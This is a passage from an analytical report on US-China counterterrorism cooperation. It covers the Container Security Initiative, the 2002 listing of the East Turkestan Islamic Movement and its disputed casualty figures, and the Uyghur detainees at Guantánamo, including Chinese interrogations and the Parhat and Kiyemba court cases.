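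The agency had spent about $850 million by the end of 2011 and had completed 42 of 100 planned projects by August 2012. GAO urged it to develop reliable performance measures and finish its plan for keeping the detectors working after the handover. The handover at Yangshan shows that China accepted responsibility for the equipment, but not how well the equipment has worked since.

### Why there was little to turn against Uyghurs

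CSI gave Beijing much less to use against Uyghurs than a shared terrorist list or a file of suspects did. One explanation is that the programme inspected containers, used technical criteria and let both governments see the results. This is broadly right, but each part needs some qualification.

The programme covered only containers bound for the United States, so it did not concern Osman Yimit, the trader with the unregistered aid fund. But American risk assessments take the exporter into account. Chinese customs reads the reasons for each inspection request, so it could learn that the Americans found a particular exporter suspicious. This resembles the problem with shared intelligence, but it was probably minor here because Chinese customs could already examine the papers and goods of anyone exporting from Shanghai.

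The criteria were partly a matter of judgement, because officers weighed intelligence and their own experience alongside the computer's rules. The programme stayed narrow because its stated target was terrorist weapons and hosts had the right to refuse. Hosts did refuse when they thought the Americans were really looking for drugs. In 2013 American customs was trying to search for other contraband at some ports, which also needed the hosts' approval. Presumably, if Beijing had sent officers to Los Angeles and they had asked about religious books bound for Xinjiang, American customs could have refused too.

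In 2007, hosts at six of 18 ports that auditors examined stopped American teams from watching scans or seeing the images. At four, hosts banned the Americans' hand-held radiation detectors, in some countries on health and safety grounds. The auditors presented these as examples and did not identify a Chinese port among them. The Americans had a better safeguard in being able to inspect the container themselves when it reached Los Angeles. They rarely re-examined one that a host had already inspected, but they didn't need anyone's permission to do so. The US had no comparable way to check what Chinese police did with a name it gave them.

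The equipment or data could still have served domestic policing. Smugglers have moved people in containers, and an X-ray machine meant to find bombs could also reveal someone trying to leave the country secretly. One host, which GAO does not name, built databases of trade information after seeing how American customs benefited from its own, and a government can search such databases for other purposes. The radiation detectors at Yangshan carry much less of this risk.

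In her account of port security, Kan mentions no case in which Chinese police used CSI scanners or cargo data against Uyghurs. This is only modest reassurance, because she was describing the agreements and the auditors were assessing American customs, not the Chinese police. Even a documented case would not necessarily show that CSI had made the difference, since Chinese customs could also open containers and buy scanners without American help.

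Beijing may not have wanted to misuse the programme. It wanted its exports to reach American shops quickly, and Shanghai and Shenzhen are far from Xinjiang. Misuse would have brought little benefit and might have risked the trade advantages. CSI is therefore good evidence that a narrow technical programme can operate without giving a partner much new power over its critics, but it is a weak test of whether such a programme would withstand a government determined to abuse it.

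The programme had some political value for Beijing. In a written statement for the Shanghai launch, Mu said that China "firmly opposes and condemns terrorism in all its forms", and U.S. Customs and Border Protection repeated the sentence when Shenzhen opened. Jiang had said much the same beside Bush in 2001. China Daily reported that at the Shanghai ceremony Bonner celebrated "the China and US alliance and solidarity" against terrorism. Chinese officials could quote that praise in an argument about Xinjiang, regardless of the limits on what inspectors could do with a container.

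## The 2002 listing of the East Turkestan Islamic Movement

Nobody outside the two governments could directly check the case against ETIM, whereas American customs officers who doubted a Chinese inspection could open the container themselves in Los Angeles. On 26 August 2002 Richard Armitage, the US deputy secretary of state, told reporters in Beijing that Washington had judged the group to be terrorist because of its "acts of violence against unarmed civilians without any regard for who was hurt". He gave few other details. Pan (2002), who reported the announcement, called it the strongest American endorsement yet of China's claim that it was fighting terrorism among the Uyghurs, not peaceful dissent.

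### Four terrorist lists

Washington never put ETIM on its official list of foreign terrorist organisations, although Pan wrote that it had. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Decision Against Group Pleases China* reported that the State Department's spokesman, Richard Boucher, said the United States would freeze the group's assets but had not decided whether to designate it officially as a terrorist organisation. The confusion is understandable, because four lists with different functions were involved.

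| List | Main effect | ETIM |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13224 (US) | Freezes assets and bans Americans from dealing with the group | Designated 19 August 2002 |
| UN 1267 list | Obliges every UN member to freeze assets and refuse entry | Added 11 September 2002 |
| Terrorist Exclusion List (US) | Bars people tied to the group from entering the country | Added 2004, removed 2020 |
| Foreign Terrorist Organization list (US) | Makes it a crime to knowingly give the group material support | Never added |

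The executive order sets a low bar for listing a group. Under the Federal Register's *Determination Pursuant to Section 1(b) of Executive Order 13224* (2002), a group must have committed, or pose "a significant risk" of committing, acts of terrorism that threaten American citizens or the country's "national security, foreign policy, or economy". A group can therefore qualify without having attacked anyone. It also need not threaten Americans directly if the State Department thinks it endangers US foreign policy. By mid-September 2002 the list held 236 people and organisations, so adding one more was not extraordinary.

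The asset freeze probably froze little money, since a few militants in Afghanistan had no obvious reason to keep funds in American banks. Armitage hoped only for "some effect". The UN list was more useful to Beijing because it bound China's neighbours and every other country where Uyghur exiles lived. The listing was also vague. The United Nations' *Security Council Committee Adds Name of an Individual and an Entity* (2002) gave three names for the organisation but named none of its members, so each government had to decide who belonged to ETIM.

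### From refusal to designation

Kan reports that on a visit to Beijing in December 2001, Taylor, the counterterrorism coordinator, said the United States did not agree that "East Turkestan" forces were terrorists. Armitage later announced nearly the opposite position.

Six weeks later, on 21 January 2002, the information office of the State Council, China's cabinet, set out Beijing's case in a paper entitled "'East Turkistan' Terrorist Forces Cannot Get Away with Impunity". *China's War on Terror in Xinjiang* (Clarke, 2008) describes it as China's first official account of Uyghur separatist terrorism in Xinjiang since 1990. The government claimed that from 1990 to 2001 "East Turkistan" forces had carried out more than 200 attacks, including bombings, assassinations, arson and poisonings, which killed 162 people and injured more than 440. It also claimed that an East Turkestan organisation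 in South Asia had bin Laden's "unstinting support" and was "an important part of his terrorist forces", according to Dawn's *Beijing defends crackdown* (2002). Beijing denied using the moment as an opportunity for repression.

The next day, Foreign Ministry spokesman Sun Yuxi said that the Uyghurs arrested during the Afghan war were East Turkestan terrorists, according to Amnesty International's *China's Anti-Terrorism Legislation and Repression in the Xinjiang Uighur Autonomous Region* (2002). China had reportedly been asking several countries since December to send such prisoners back.

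The paper was also meant for readers in China. China Daily (2002) quoted an imam in Urumqi who had believed that "a small handful of people" committed much of the violence, but said he had now realised the true nature and background of the East Turkestan forces. An imam speaking to a state newspaper was hardly free to disagree, but his statement shows that Beijing wanted people to see the violence as the work of an organised enemy with foreign backers rather than as scattered crimes.

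Critics found the paper hard to check. UNPO (2006), an organisation that represents peoples without a state, pointed out that the casualty totals rested on what Beijing called "incomplete statistics". It also complained that Beijing had named groups nobody had heard of before or since. UNPO advocates for the Uyghurs, but anyone can confirm its first objection in the paper.

Chinese officials pressed Washington for months to list ETIM. In March 2002 the State Department was still criticising Beijing for abuses against dissidents in Xinjiang. The department designated ETIM on 19 August, and Armitage announced the decision a week later. Neither he nor Boucher explained why the administration had changed its position.

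The United States, China, Afghanistan and Kyrgyzstan then asked the Security Council to list the group, and the Council's sanctions committee did so on 11 September 2002. The Chinese Foreign Ministry (2003) welcomed the decision and called ETIM "a part of the international terrorist forces". The United States added the group to its Terrorist Exclusion List in 2004.

### A small group with several names

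Some Uyghur exiles doubted that ETIM was a real organisation. Enver Can, president of the East Turkestan National Congress in Munich, told RFE/RL (2002) that it was "almost nonexistent". He described a few people who had fled through Central Asia to Pakistan and Afghanistan and joined one group or another there to get by.

The name ETIM was obscure. The earliest mention Kan found was in a Russian newspaper in July 2000. In August 2001 a scholar at the Xinjiang Academy of Social Sciences gave a detailed account of the "three evils" without naming ETIM. Chinese officials first mentioned it at a Foreign Ministry news conference that November, but did not blame it for any particular attack.

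Yet the organisation did exist, though its members used other names for it. Its leader, Hasan Mahsum, called it the East Turkistan Islamic Party when he spoke to Radio Free Asia in January 2002. His followers later used the name Turkistan Islamic Party (TIP), which they said dated from 1999. A Uyghur prisoner at Guantánamo told a military tribunal that he had seen Mahsum at the Uyghur camp in Afghanistan. Potter (2013) considers most of the groups named in Chinese sources to be short-lived groupings of individuals, but treats ETIM as an active organisation.

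Pakistani soldiers killed Mahsum in October 2003. Two months later, the Chinese Ministry of Public Security published its first list of wanted terrorists, with him at the top. The list left out Abdul Haq, who had taken over as leader, according to a TIP statement that month. Kan thinks the ministry was either mistaken or deliberately misleading. If it was mistaken, Beijing knew rather little about the one Uyghur group it had persuaded others to list.

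### Contact with al-Qaeda

Mahsum said his group had no "organizational links" with al-Qaeda or the Taliban and had received no money from bin Laden, though he admitted some individual Uyghurs had been involved with the Taliban. He had an obvious reason to deny closer ties, since American aircraft were bombing al-Qaeda in Afghanistan at the time.

His deputy, Abudula Kariaji, gave a different account to the Wall Street Journal in 2004. He said the group had met bin Laden in 1999, and that bin Laden let some Uyghurs train in Afghanistan but did not support their campaign to overthrow Chinese rule, which was not an Arab cause. He also said ETIM had sent militants into China after training them in small arms and explosives. This seems to me the most useful testimony on either side, because his admission about the militants damaged his own organisation and his account of bin Laden's indifference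 did not help Beijing's case.

The U.S. Treasury's *Press Statement on the UN Designation of The Eastern Turkistan Islamic Movement* claimed that ETIM had "a close financial relationship with al-Qaida" and that al-Qaeda and the Taliban had paid for many of its members to train. But the only sources it named were press reports, Russian ones from August 2000 about a meeting with bin Laden in Kandahar and a Hong Kong one from July 2002 in which captured militants said that ETIM's leaders still worked with him.

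The U.S. government may have had better evidence that it kept secret. Unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that Uyghurs captured in Afghanistan had confirmed the connection, and the State Department later wrote that some Uyghurs trained by al-Qaeda had returned to China. But in a Guantánamo case, a U.S. appeals court found that the government had not presented sufficient evidence that ETIM was associated with al-Qaeda or the Taliban.

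The clearest link to al-Qaeda's leadership came later. In April 2009 the Security Council's committee listed Abdul Haq, and Washington designated him soon afterwards, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Targets Leader of Group Tied to Al Qaida* (2009). The Treasury said he was on al-Qaeda's consultative council as of 2005 and in January 2008 had ordered attacks on Chinese cities that were to host Olympic events. It did not claim that those attacks took place.

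If the council seat is real, al-Qaeda had by then accepted a Uyghur leader among its senior figures, but that is poor evidence of how close the two groups were in 2002. The American invasion drove the survivors of both groups into Pakistan's tribal areas, and Mahsum died in a raid on an al-Qaeda compound there, according to *Eastern Turkistan Islamic Movement (ETIM) Narrative*, a profile by the terrorism research centre START. The war may well have pushed the Uyghur militants closer to al-Qaeda than they had been when Washington listed them.

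*America Helps China Crack Down on Domestic 'Enemies'* (Carpenter, 2002), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute that criticized the listing, conceded that ETIM appeared to have had "some contact with al-Qaeda". Contact and training may be enough for the UN list, which covers groups "associated with" al-Qaeda, but they do not make ETIM an important part of bin Laden's forces.

### Attacks on civilians

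Armitage said the designation was for violence against civilians, but the public evidence of this is weaker than the evidence of links to al-Qaeda. No group calling itself ETIM claimed any attack in the 1990s. Larry Wortzel, a former American military attaché in Beijing, told the Los Angeles Times that ETIM had murdered and beheaded people, "particularly Han Chinese", but the newspaper gave no example.

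The Security Council's committee later published its reasons. The UN Security Council's *Eastern Turkistan Islamic Movement* names four violent acts by the group's members:

- an explosion that destroyed a warehouse at Urumqi railway station in May 1998
- an armed robbery of 247,000 yuan in Urumqi in February 1999
- an explosion in the city of Hetian in March 1999
- violent resistance to arrest in Xinhe county in June 1999

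Two of these are not obviously terrorism. The 1997 Urumqi bus bombings, the clearest case of an attack on civilians, are not among the four. The explosion in Hetian is also awkward for Beijing, because its January 2002 paper describes no bombings in Xinjiang after 1998. The committee's summary draws at least partly on Chinese information, since it includes counts of weapons that Chinese police had seized. Either the Chinese government left the Hetian bombing out of its 2002 paper or someone found it later.

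The other allegation was that ETIM had been planning attacks on American interests abroad, including the US embassy in Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan. The US embassy in Beijing made this allegation on 28 August 2002, two days after Armitage's announcement. That May, Kyrgyzstan had deported two suspected ETIM members to China. The Kyrgyz authorities said the men had been planning to attack embassies, trade centres and public gathering places, and the UN committee later wrote that one of them had watched several embassies and markets.

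The alleged plot against the U.S. embassy in Bishkek matters because the Treasury acknowledged that ETIM "did not originally target U.S. nationals". Without the plot, Washington would have had to justify the designation mainly by the danger to its foreign policy or to national security in general. The Kyrgyz foreign minister, Askar Aitmatov, told the Washington Post that there was reason to believe the embassy had been a target. His evidence was that one Uyghur had a map of embassies in the city. No attack took place, and Kyrgyzstan had already sent the suspects to China, where outsiders could not question them. The plot may have been real, but the public evidence for it is thin.

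### How ETIM acquired 162 deaths

Radio Free Asia's *Separatist Leader Vows to Target Chinese Government* (2003) recounts that in January 2002 Beijing attributed the 200 attacks and 162 deaths to various Uyghur separatist groups. By late August the US embassy in Beijing was attributing them to ETIM, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2002), a partisan outlet that opposed the listing.

The Treasury's own statement of September 2002 confirms the change. The Treasury wrote that "elements of" ETIM "reportedly committed over 200 acts of terrorism" from 1990 to 2001, with at least 162 deaths and over 440 injuries. These are Beijing's figures for the same period, now attributed to one organisation. "Reportedly" and "elements of" soften the claim a little, but the Treasury did not disclose that the numbers came from the Chinese government or that Beijing had attributed them to many groups.

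A Chinese spokesman was more careful than the Americans about attributing deaths to ETIM. After the UN listing, VOA reported, he said that militants seeking an independent state had killed 166 people since 1990. He accused ETIM of many attacks but did not attribute all the deaths to it. Most likely, whoever drafted the American version copied the totals from Beijing's paper and attributed them to the group that Washington had just listed. That would be carelessness rather than deceit, but it still casts doubt on James Kelly's assurance in December of that year that Washington was making its judgements independently.

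The UN committee used a lower number, but its basis is also unclear. After naming the four acts of 1998 and 1999, the committee states that "these incidents" killed 140 people and injured 371. If the phrase means only those four, then a warehouse explosion, a robbery, a bomb and a violent arrest caused almost nine-tenths of the deaths Beijing had counted in twelve years. More probably, the committee meant a longer list of incidents that it did not publish. Either way, readers cannot match the deaths to particular incidents.

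The larger number then appeared in academic research. Naarajarvi found that frequently cited Chinese studies attributed about 200 attacks and 162 deaths to ETIM. Naarajarvi thinks that most of the incidents occurred, but that many were probably carried out by individuals who didn't belong to any organisation. The figures also amount to about 0.8 deaths per attack, which is surprisingly low for a supposed branch of al-Qaeda.

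The misattribution undercut Washington's stated aim of condemning one small group and leaving other Uyghurs alone. By blaming that group for all the violence, Washington presented a decade of unrest with many causes as a single terrorist campaign linked to bin Laden, which was close to the account Beijing had already been giving. Clarke argues that the listing did much to obscure what had been happening in Xinjiang.

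### The bombings of 1998

The Chinese totals were doubtful. In the January 2002 paper, Beijing described a series of terrorist bombings between February and April 1998 that injured 11 people. Kan looked for 1998 reports of the bombings in Chinese or foreign media and found none.

Officials' statements at the time point the other way. Speaking in Beijing in early 1998 and early 1999, Xinjiang's party secretary, Wang Lequan, and its chairman, Abdulahat Abdurixit, said that there were no major violent incidents in 1998. In April 1998 an official journal declared that China had no terrorist organisations and that no international terrorist group had penetrated the country. It cited bombings from 1997 but none from 1998. In May a vice chairman of Xinjiang, Zhang Zhou, did tell foreign reporters about an explosion near Kashgar earlier that year, but he said that it had caused no casualties.

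These statements do not prove that Beijing invented the bombings. Officials in 1998 wanted to attract investors, so they had reason to play down trouble, and small bombs that injured 11 people might not have counted as a "major" incident. Zhang's admission suggests that something did explode. But he denied that anyone was hurt, and an official who was already admitting an explosion had less to gain by hiding minor injuries. The May 1998 warehouse explosion that the UN committee cites is even harder to reconcile with the chairman's and party secretary's assurances, because it happened at the regional capital's main railway station.

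The Chinese government therefore misinformed the public either in 1998 or in 2002. It downplayed the violence when it wanted investment and emphasized it when it wanted recognition as a victim of terrorism. Millward compared Chinese official documents with international press accounts and found much of the record inaccurate, questionable or contradictory. US officials could have noticed the conflict between the 1998 and 2002 accounts from published sources alone.

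### Was the listing a trade?

Many observers concluded that Washington had listed ETIM in exchange for something, but they disagreed about whether it was Chinese controls on missile exports, a successful summit or Chinese acquiescence over Iraq.

The missile theory is based on timing. On 25 August 2002, the day before Armitage's announcement, China published rules on missile technology exports that Washington had wanted for years. Chinese leaders had approved them several days earlier, at about the time the State Department designated ETIM. The Los Angeles Times could not establish a connection. In return for the rules, Beijing also wanted the United States to end its ban on launching commercial satellites on Chinese rockets, which Armitage said would be settled in later negotiations. If China issued the rules in exchange for something, an end to the satellite ban is a more plausible candidate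 than the ETIM listing.

The summit explains the timing better. Armitage described his trip mainly as preparation for Jiang's October visit to Bush's ranch, and he delivered the news about ETIM in person after a day of meetings with Chinese leaders. Governments normally freeze assets without warning so that nobody can move the money first. Armitage announced this freeze eight days before 3 September, when the Treasury's sanctions office added ETIM to the list that banks check, according to OFAC's *SDGT Designation* (2002). This order suggests that the announcement's effect in Beijing mattered more than freezing the money. Carpenter also saw the listing this way, calling it a "highly desirable present" meant to repair relations after the quarrels over the spy plane and Taiwan.

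The most serious accusation is that the United States listed the movement in exchange for Chinese support on Iraq. The Bush administration was preparing for war there and wanted the backing of the Security Council, where China had a veto. In October 2002, McNeal and Dumbaugh reported that some European allies suspected such a trade. UNPO (2012) made the same argument. Armitage discussed Iraq with his hosts in Beijing and said that Washington was grateful for China's support in the Council.

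The evidence that Washington had a motive to trade the listing for Chinese support on Iraq is stronger than the evidence that it made such a trade. China voted in November 2002 for Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final chance to disarm, but so did all fourteen other members of the Council, including Syria. The Council never authorised the invasion, so if Washington did trade the listing for Chinese support for the war, it received very little.

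Kelly's denial that the listing was a concession to Beijing counts against all three theories. It is weak evidence on its own, because an official responsible for relations with China would have said this whether or not it was true.

Officials' later actions are better evidence, and they suggest that at least some Americans in government believed the case against ETIM. They added the group to the Terrorist Exclusion List in 2004, after the invasion of Iraq, when they no longer needed China's vote on the war. In July 2008 Eric Edelman, the under secretary of defence for policy, was still writing to Congress that ETIM had received money from al-Qaeda. He was defending the detention of Uyghurs at Guantánamo, so he was not neutral, but his department had no obvious reason to still be doing Beijing a favour six years after the listing.

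US officials could have sincerely believed the group was a terrorist threat and still have listed it as a favour to Beijing. Between December 2001 and August 2002, they obtained new information from prisoners and from Kyrgyzstan, and also gained new reasons to please Beijing. The executive order's low standard allowed them to list a group with a few trained militants and some contact with bin Laden, but nothing forced them to do so, or to announce it in Beijing before a summit. I think they most likely had evidence they considered good enough and chose to use it when it would most help relations with China. That would not amount to a trade, though Beijing got the same terrorist designation that a trade would have given it.

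Washington tried to limit what the label covered. In December 2002 it sent Lorne Craner, the assistant secretary of state for human rights, to speak at Xinjiang University in Urumqi. He condemned ETIM, then said he had come to "reaffirm our friendship for the peaceful people of Xinjiang". The United States also refused to list any other Uyghur organisation, although the East Turkistan Liberation Organization, which Beijing had accused in its January 2002 paper, was a plausible candidate. In 2003 the group's leader, Mehmet Emin Hazret, denied any violence or links to al-Qaeda, but said it would inevitably set up a military wing against the Chinese government.

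The refusal rules out a standing arrangement in which Washington would endorse whichever groups Beijing named, but not a single favour in 2002. It also could not stop Beijing from applying the terrorist label more widely on its own. In December 2003 the Ministry of Public Security published its list, naming four "East Turkistan terrorist organizations" and demanding foreign help against them. Two were ETIM and Hazret's group. The others were the World Uyghur Youth Congress, which merged the next year into an exile federation that TIP itself later described as peaceful, and the East Turkistan Information Center.

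## The Uyghur detainees at Guantánamo

When the United States listed ETIM in August 2002, it was holding 22 Uyghurs, all Chinese citizens, at Guantánamo Bay. By most accounts, Chinese interrogators came to question them within weeks of the listing. US government lawyers later cited the listing as a reason to keep the men there. Seventeen were still at the base six years later, although the Defense Department had reportedly begun deciding in late 2003 that most of the 22 could be released.

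### From Tora Bora to Cuba

Huzaifa Parhat left China in May 2001. He later told the FBI that he had fled "oppression and torture", citing forced abortions, high taxes and the seizure of land. In June he reached a Uyghur camp in the Tora Bora mountains of Afghanistan, where he learned to take apart and clean a rifle and a pistol, stood guard and helped to build a house. He said he wanted the training only to fight the Chinese government.

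American aircraft destroyed the camp in mid-October. In *Huzaifa Parhat v. Robert M. Gates*, appeals judge Garland (2008) relied on Parhat's undisputed testimony for what happened next. Parhat and seventeen other Uyghurs, all unarmed, fled and eventually crossed into Pakistan. Villagers fed and sheltered them, then handed them to Pakistani officials in about December 2001, and the officials gave them to the US military. Kan writes that the Pakistanis lured the men into a mosque to hand them over. In *Statement of Tom Parker*, his testimony to Congress for Amnesty International USA, Parker (2009) adds that Pakistani forces reportedly sold them.

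The military took Parhat to Guantánamo in June 2002 and held him as an "enemy combatant". The term covered anyone who was part of or supported the Taliban, al-Qaeda or "associated forces" fighting the United States or its partners. According to Kan, the Defense Department reportedly classed only seven of the 22 Uyghurs as enemy combatants. It concluded that five others had been in the wrong place at the wrong time and that the remaining ten were low-risk detainees whose enemy was Beijing. In 2003 a military officer who reviewed Parhat's case recommended his conditional release.

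Parhat stayed at Guantánamo because the US government would not send the Uyghurs to China or admit them to the United States, and could not find another country to take them.

### The Chinese interrogators

The first public allegation came in May 2004, when Amnesty International reported "credible allegations" that the United States had let Chinese officials question the Uyghurs at Guantánamo in September 2002, and that these officials had threatened them. Amnesty also alleged that the men had endured sleep deprivation, hours of forced sitting and manipulation of their surroundings, partly at the Chinese delegation's direction. The Defense Department did not comment publicly or deny the report.

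Official confirmation of part of this came four years later. Glenn Fine, the Justice Department's inspector general, had surveyed more than 1,000 FBI employees about what they saw at military prisons. Bill Delahunt, a Democratic congressman, asked him about the Uyghurs at a hearing on 4 June 2008, published as the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *City on the Hill or Prison on the Bay* (2008). Fine said FBI agents had told his office that on the night before the Chinese questioned the Uyghurs, someone woke the men every 15 minutes "to put them in a position to be interrogated". Soldiers called the technique the "frequent flyer program".

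In his written testimony, *Statement of Glenn A. Fine*, Fine (2008) explains that the military used this technique to weaken detainees' resistance to questioning and undermine relationships within a cell block. He dates the policy that explicitly approved "sleep adjustment" at Guantánamo to April 2003, after the Chinese interrogations.

Fine relied mainly on FBI witnesses, had no access to some military witnesses, and did not try to decide whether soldiers had broken their own rules. When Delahunt asked whether American interrogators had "collaborated" with Chinese agents, Fine said yes, but he then kept to what the FBI agents had reported. His testimony therefore supports Amnesty's account of the visit and the lost sleep, but does not establish that Chinese officials ordered the treatment.

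The date is also uncertain. Parker quotes the inspector general's written report, in which an FBI agent placed the Chinese interrogations "prior to April 2002". Amnesty and *Delahunt Hearing* (2009), from the Office of Rep. Bill Delahunt, both give September 2002. *Delahunt Hearing* adds that the delegation stayed seven to ten days and that all 22 men had to meet it. Either there were two visits or one of the dates is wrong. If the Chinese came before April, Washington gave them access to Uyghur prisoners months before it agreed to list ETIM.

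American officials had apparently promised the men that no Chinese interrogator would take part in their questioning. Ricardo Urbina, the federal judge who later heard their case, expressed concern in August 2008 that they had faced one despite this assurance. Dana Rohrabacher, the senior Republican on Delahunt's subcommittee, writes in *Rep. Dana Rohrabacher on the Uighurs* that a man who called himself a White House representative threatened to send one detainee back to China if he did not cooperate.

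The detainees also claimed that the Americans gave the Chinese officials personal files on them and their families. Kan reports this allegation but does not say that anyone else confirmed it. If it is true, it may have been the most damaging part of the visit, because the Chinese police could reach the detainees' relatives in Xinjiang even while the men were held in Cuba. Parhat's FBI interview of May 2002 recorded his complaints about Chinese rule and his reasons for leaving. Chinese police could use an interview like that to identify a family for questioning, even if the man never came home.

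Delahunt and Rohrabacher later asked to interview the remaining Uyghurs, with the permission of the men's lawyers, but the Defense Department refused. Its spokesman, Bryan Whitman, said that only people acting in an official capacity could question detainees. In practice, this rule let in Chinese security agents but kept out the two congressmen investigating their visit. Rohrabacher had defended much of what American interrogators did at Guantánamo, but at the June 2008 hearing he called it "ridiculous" to let China, of all countries, question these men.

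### Parhat v. Gates

A panel of three military officers, called a Combatant Status Review Tribunal, heard Parhat's case on 6 December 2004. It presumed that the government's evidence was "genuine and accurate" unless he rebutted it, but he could not see the classified part. The officer assigned to help him was not a lawyer, could not share the classified evidence and had no duty to keep their conversations confidential.

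The tribunal ruled that Parhat was an enemy combatant. It also called him "an attractive candidate for release" and urged the government not to force him back to China, where he would "almost certainly be treated harshly".

Parhat went to court in July 2005, but Congress passed two laws, in December 2005 and October 2006, that barred Guantánamo prisoners from seeking habeas corpus, the traditional way to make a government justify a detention before a judge. The first law left them a narrower review by the federal appeals court in Washington. That court decided his case on 20 June 2008, the first time it had considered the merits of a tribunal's decision.

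The government had to prove that Parhat was part of ETIM or supported it, that ETIM was associated with al-Qaeda or the Taliban, and that ETIM was fighting the United States or its partners. His lawyer, Sabin Willett, called this a "two-step affiliation theory" at oral argument, according to the transcript in the D.C. Circuit's *Huzaifa Parhat v. Robert M. Gates* (2008). Nobody claimed that Parhat himself belonged to al-Qaeda or had fought Americans.

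The evidence on the first point, Parhat's ties to ETIM, came almost entirely from Parhat and other Uyghurs. Parhat said that Mahsum, who led ETIM, was a leader at the camp. His lawyers argued that this did not make it an ETIM camp, and that cleaning a rifle there was not support for the group. The court left the question open because the evidence on the other two points was weaker.

For those, the government relied mainly on four classified intelligence documents, one from the State Department and three from the Defense Department. The documents contained statements that ETIM had "reportedly" done things, or was "suspected of" doing them, but almost never identified who had reported or suspected it. They included neither the underlying reports nor any assessment of their reliability. The tribunal managed to check two of the statements against other information and found reason to doubt both.

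The government's other evidence had a similar weakness. One Uyghur, Akhdar Basit, told an interviewer that a camp leader had said the Taliban provided the camp. Garland noted that the Taliban were then the government of Afghanistan and no doubt housed orphanages too. The tribunal also had not received evidence, from another Uyghur's hearing, that the camp existed before the Taliban took power.

Parhat's lawyers argued that several key statements in the documents came from the Chinese government, and that Beijing was not an objective source on Uyghurs. The court said the lawyers offered "substantial support" for both claims, though censors removed the details from the public version of the opinion. The suspicion was reasonable, since the Treasury had already repeated Beijing's casualty figures without attribution. The judges objected that neither they nor the tribunal could tell whether China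 was the source, but they did not find that it was.

The government replied that several claims appeared in at least three of the documents. Garland answered with a line from Lewis Carroll's *The Hunting of the Snark*, "What I tell you three times is true." Much of the wording was identical, so the later documents may have copied the earlier ones, and all of them may have rested on a single source. The government also argued that the two departments would not have put unreliable statements into intelligence documents. Garland wrote that this argument came "perilously close to suggesting that whatever the government says must be treated as true".

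Finally, the government's lawyers cited the American and UN listings of ETIM. The court would not rely on them because nobody had shown them to Parhat's tribunal. It also observed that neither list disclosed the grounds for the designation. A judge weighing the listings as evidence could therefore see that two authorities had called ETIM terrorist, but not whether they had separate reasons or had both relied on the same Chinese reports.

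The judges found that the government had not given evidence a court could assess for its claim that ETIM had ties to al-Qaeda. They did not find that the claim was false. They told the government to release Parhat, transfer him or hold a new tribunal with better evidence. On 30 September 2008 the Justice Department instead conceded that all 17 Uyghurs still at Guantánamo were "no longer enemy combatants". Their lawyers objected to "no longer" because they maintained that the men had never been enemy combatants.

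### A release order that released nobody

Eight days before the Parhat decision, the Supreme Court had restored the prisoners' right to habeas corpus, so the Uyghurs could now ask a judge to free them. On 7 October 2008 Urbina ordered the government to release the 17 into the United States, "because the Constitution prohibits indefinite detention without cause". Uyghurs around Washington and a religious community in Tallahassee, Florida, offered to help them settle.

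The appeals court blocked the order the next day and extended the block on 20 October by two votes to one. The Justice Department had argued that the men had received "military training". Judge Judith Rogers, dissenting, wrote that if firearms training alone made people dangerous, millions of American residents would be dangerous too. The Justice Department's argument also damaged the search for a host country by the State Department, whose diplomats were telling other governments that the men were safe. Clint Williamson, the ambassador in charge of the search, had to cancel an imminent trip.

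On 18 February 2009 the appeals court reversed Urbina's order in the case, known as *Kiyemba*. Judge Raymond Randolph wrote, "The question here is not whether petitioners should be released, but where." He and Judge Karen Henderson held that courts could not overrule the executive's decision to keep the men out of the country. Rogers agreed only that Urbina had acted too soon, because he should first have considered whether immigration law allowed the government to detain them.

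The Uyghurs appealed, but on 1 March 2010 the Supreme Court declined to decide the case, in part because the men had by then received offers of resettlement elsewhere. The Court left open whether a judge can free a prisoner whom the government has no right to hold and no country will take.

In May 2009 both chambers of Congress passed spending bills that barred using the money to release any Guantánamo detainee into the United States. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, had told senators a few weeks earlier that it was hard to ask other countries to take people whom Washington considered harmless "if we won't take any of them ourselves".

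### China's demands and the search for a home

Beijing called the men terrorist suspects and demanded their return, doing so again on the day of Urbina's order. In June 2009 its Foreign Ministry objected to any other country accepting them. American officials refused to return them because they feared China would torture them, as JURIST's *House subcommittee questions Uighur terrorist classification* (2009) reported. Colin Powell said in August 2004 that "the Uighurs are not going back to China". According to Kan, however, the State Department reportedly considered returning them to China as an alternative to letting them settle in America.

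The United States asked more than 100 countries to accept them. By July 2010, when Kan updated her survey, four had agreed.

| Destination | Date | Uyghurs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Albania | May 2006 | 5 |
| Bermuda | June 2009 | 4 |
| Palau | November 2009 | 6 |
| Switzerland | February 2010 (announced) | 2 |
| Still at Guantánamo | July 2010 | 5 |

China demanded that Albania extradite the first five, and Albania refused. The men lived in a refugee centre and later reportedly found work making pizzas. One of them, Adil Hakimjan, won asylum in Sweden in February 2009.

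Palau, a Pacific state that recognises Taiwan rather than Beijing, offered in June 2009 to take all 17 remaining men. Bermuda unexpectedly took four the next day. Some of the others doubted that Palau could protect them from China, and only six went there. Switzerland accepted two brothers, Arkin Mahmud and Bahtiyar Mahnut, on humanitarian grounds. Mahmud had developed mental health problems in detention, and Mahnut had refused to leave without him.

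El Salvador took two of the last five in 2012, and Slovakia took the other three at the end of 2013.

### The case for holding them

In a July 2008 letter to Congress, Edelman, the Pentagon's policy chief, wrote that many of the detainees had received "terrorist training" at a camp run by ETIM or had said they belonged to the group. Parhat admitted he had gone to Afghanistan to join the resistance against China. The men's defenders sometimes described them simply as refugees, without mentioning the camp. Like any government whose citizens are learning to use weapons against it, Beijing had a legitimate interest in asking who the men were and who had trained them.

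Some members of Congress also thought the men might endanger Americans. In May 2009 Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman who had long criticised Beijing's treatment of the Uyghurs, asked Barack Obama to declassify the intelligence about the detainees before freeing any of them in the United States. The request was sensible, because the public could not judge whether the men were dangerous without seeing that intelligence.

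But the training proves less than Edelman suggested. Basit had acknowledged weapons training at the same camp, and the government had already cleared him and sent him to Albania. His release is hard to reconcile with the view that training there was reason enough to hold the others. Edelman was also writing five weeks after the appeals court had rejected the evidence linking ETIM to al-Qaeda, and the Justice Department abandoned the enemy combatant claim two months later. Even strong evidence against some of the men would have justified asking them precise questions, but not keeping all 22 awake or handing over files on their relatives.

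### Who protected the men

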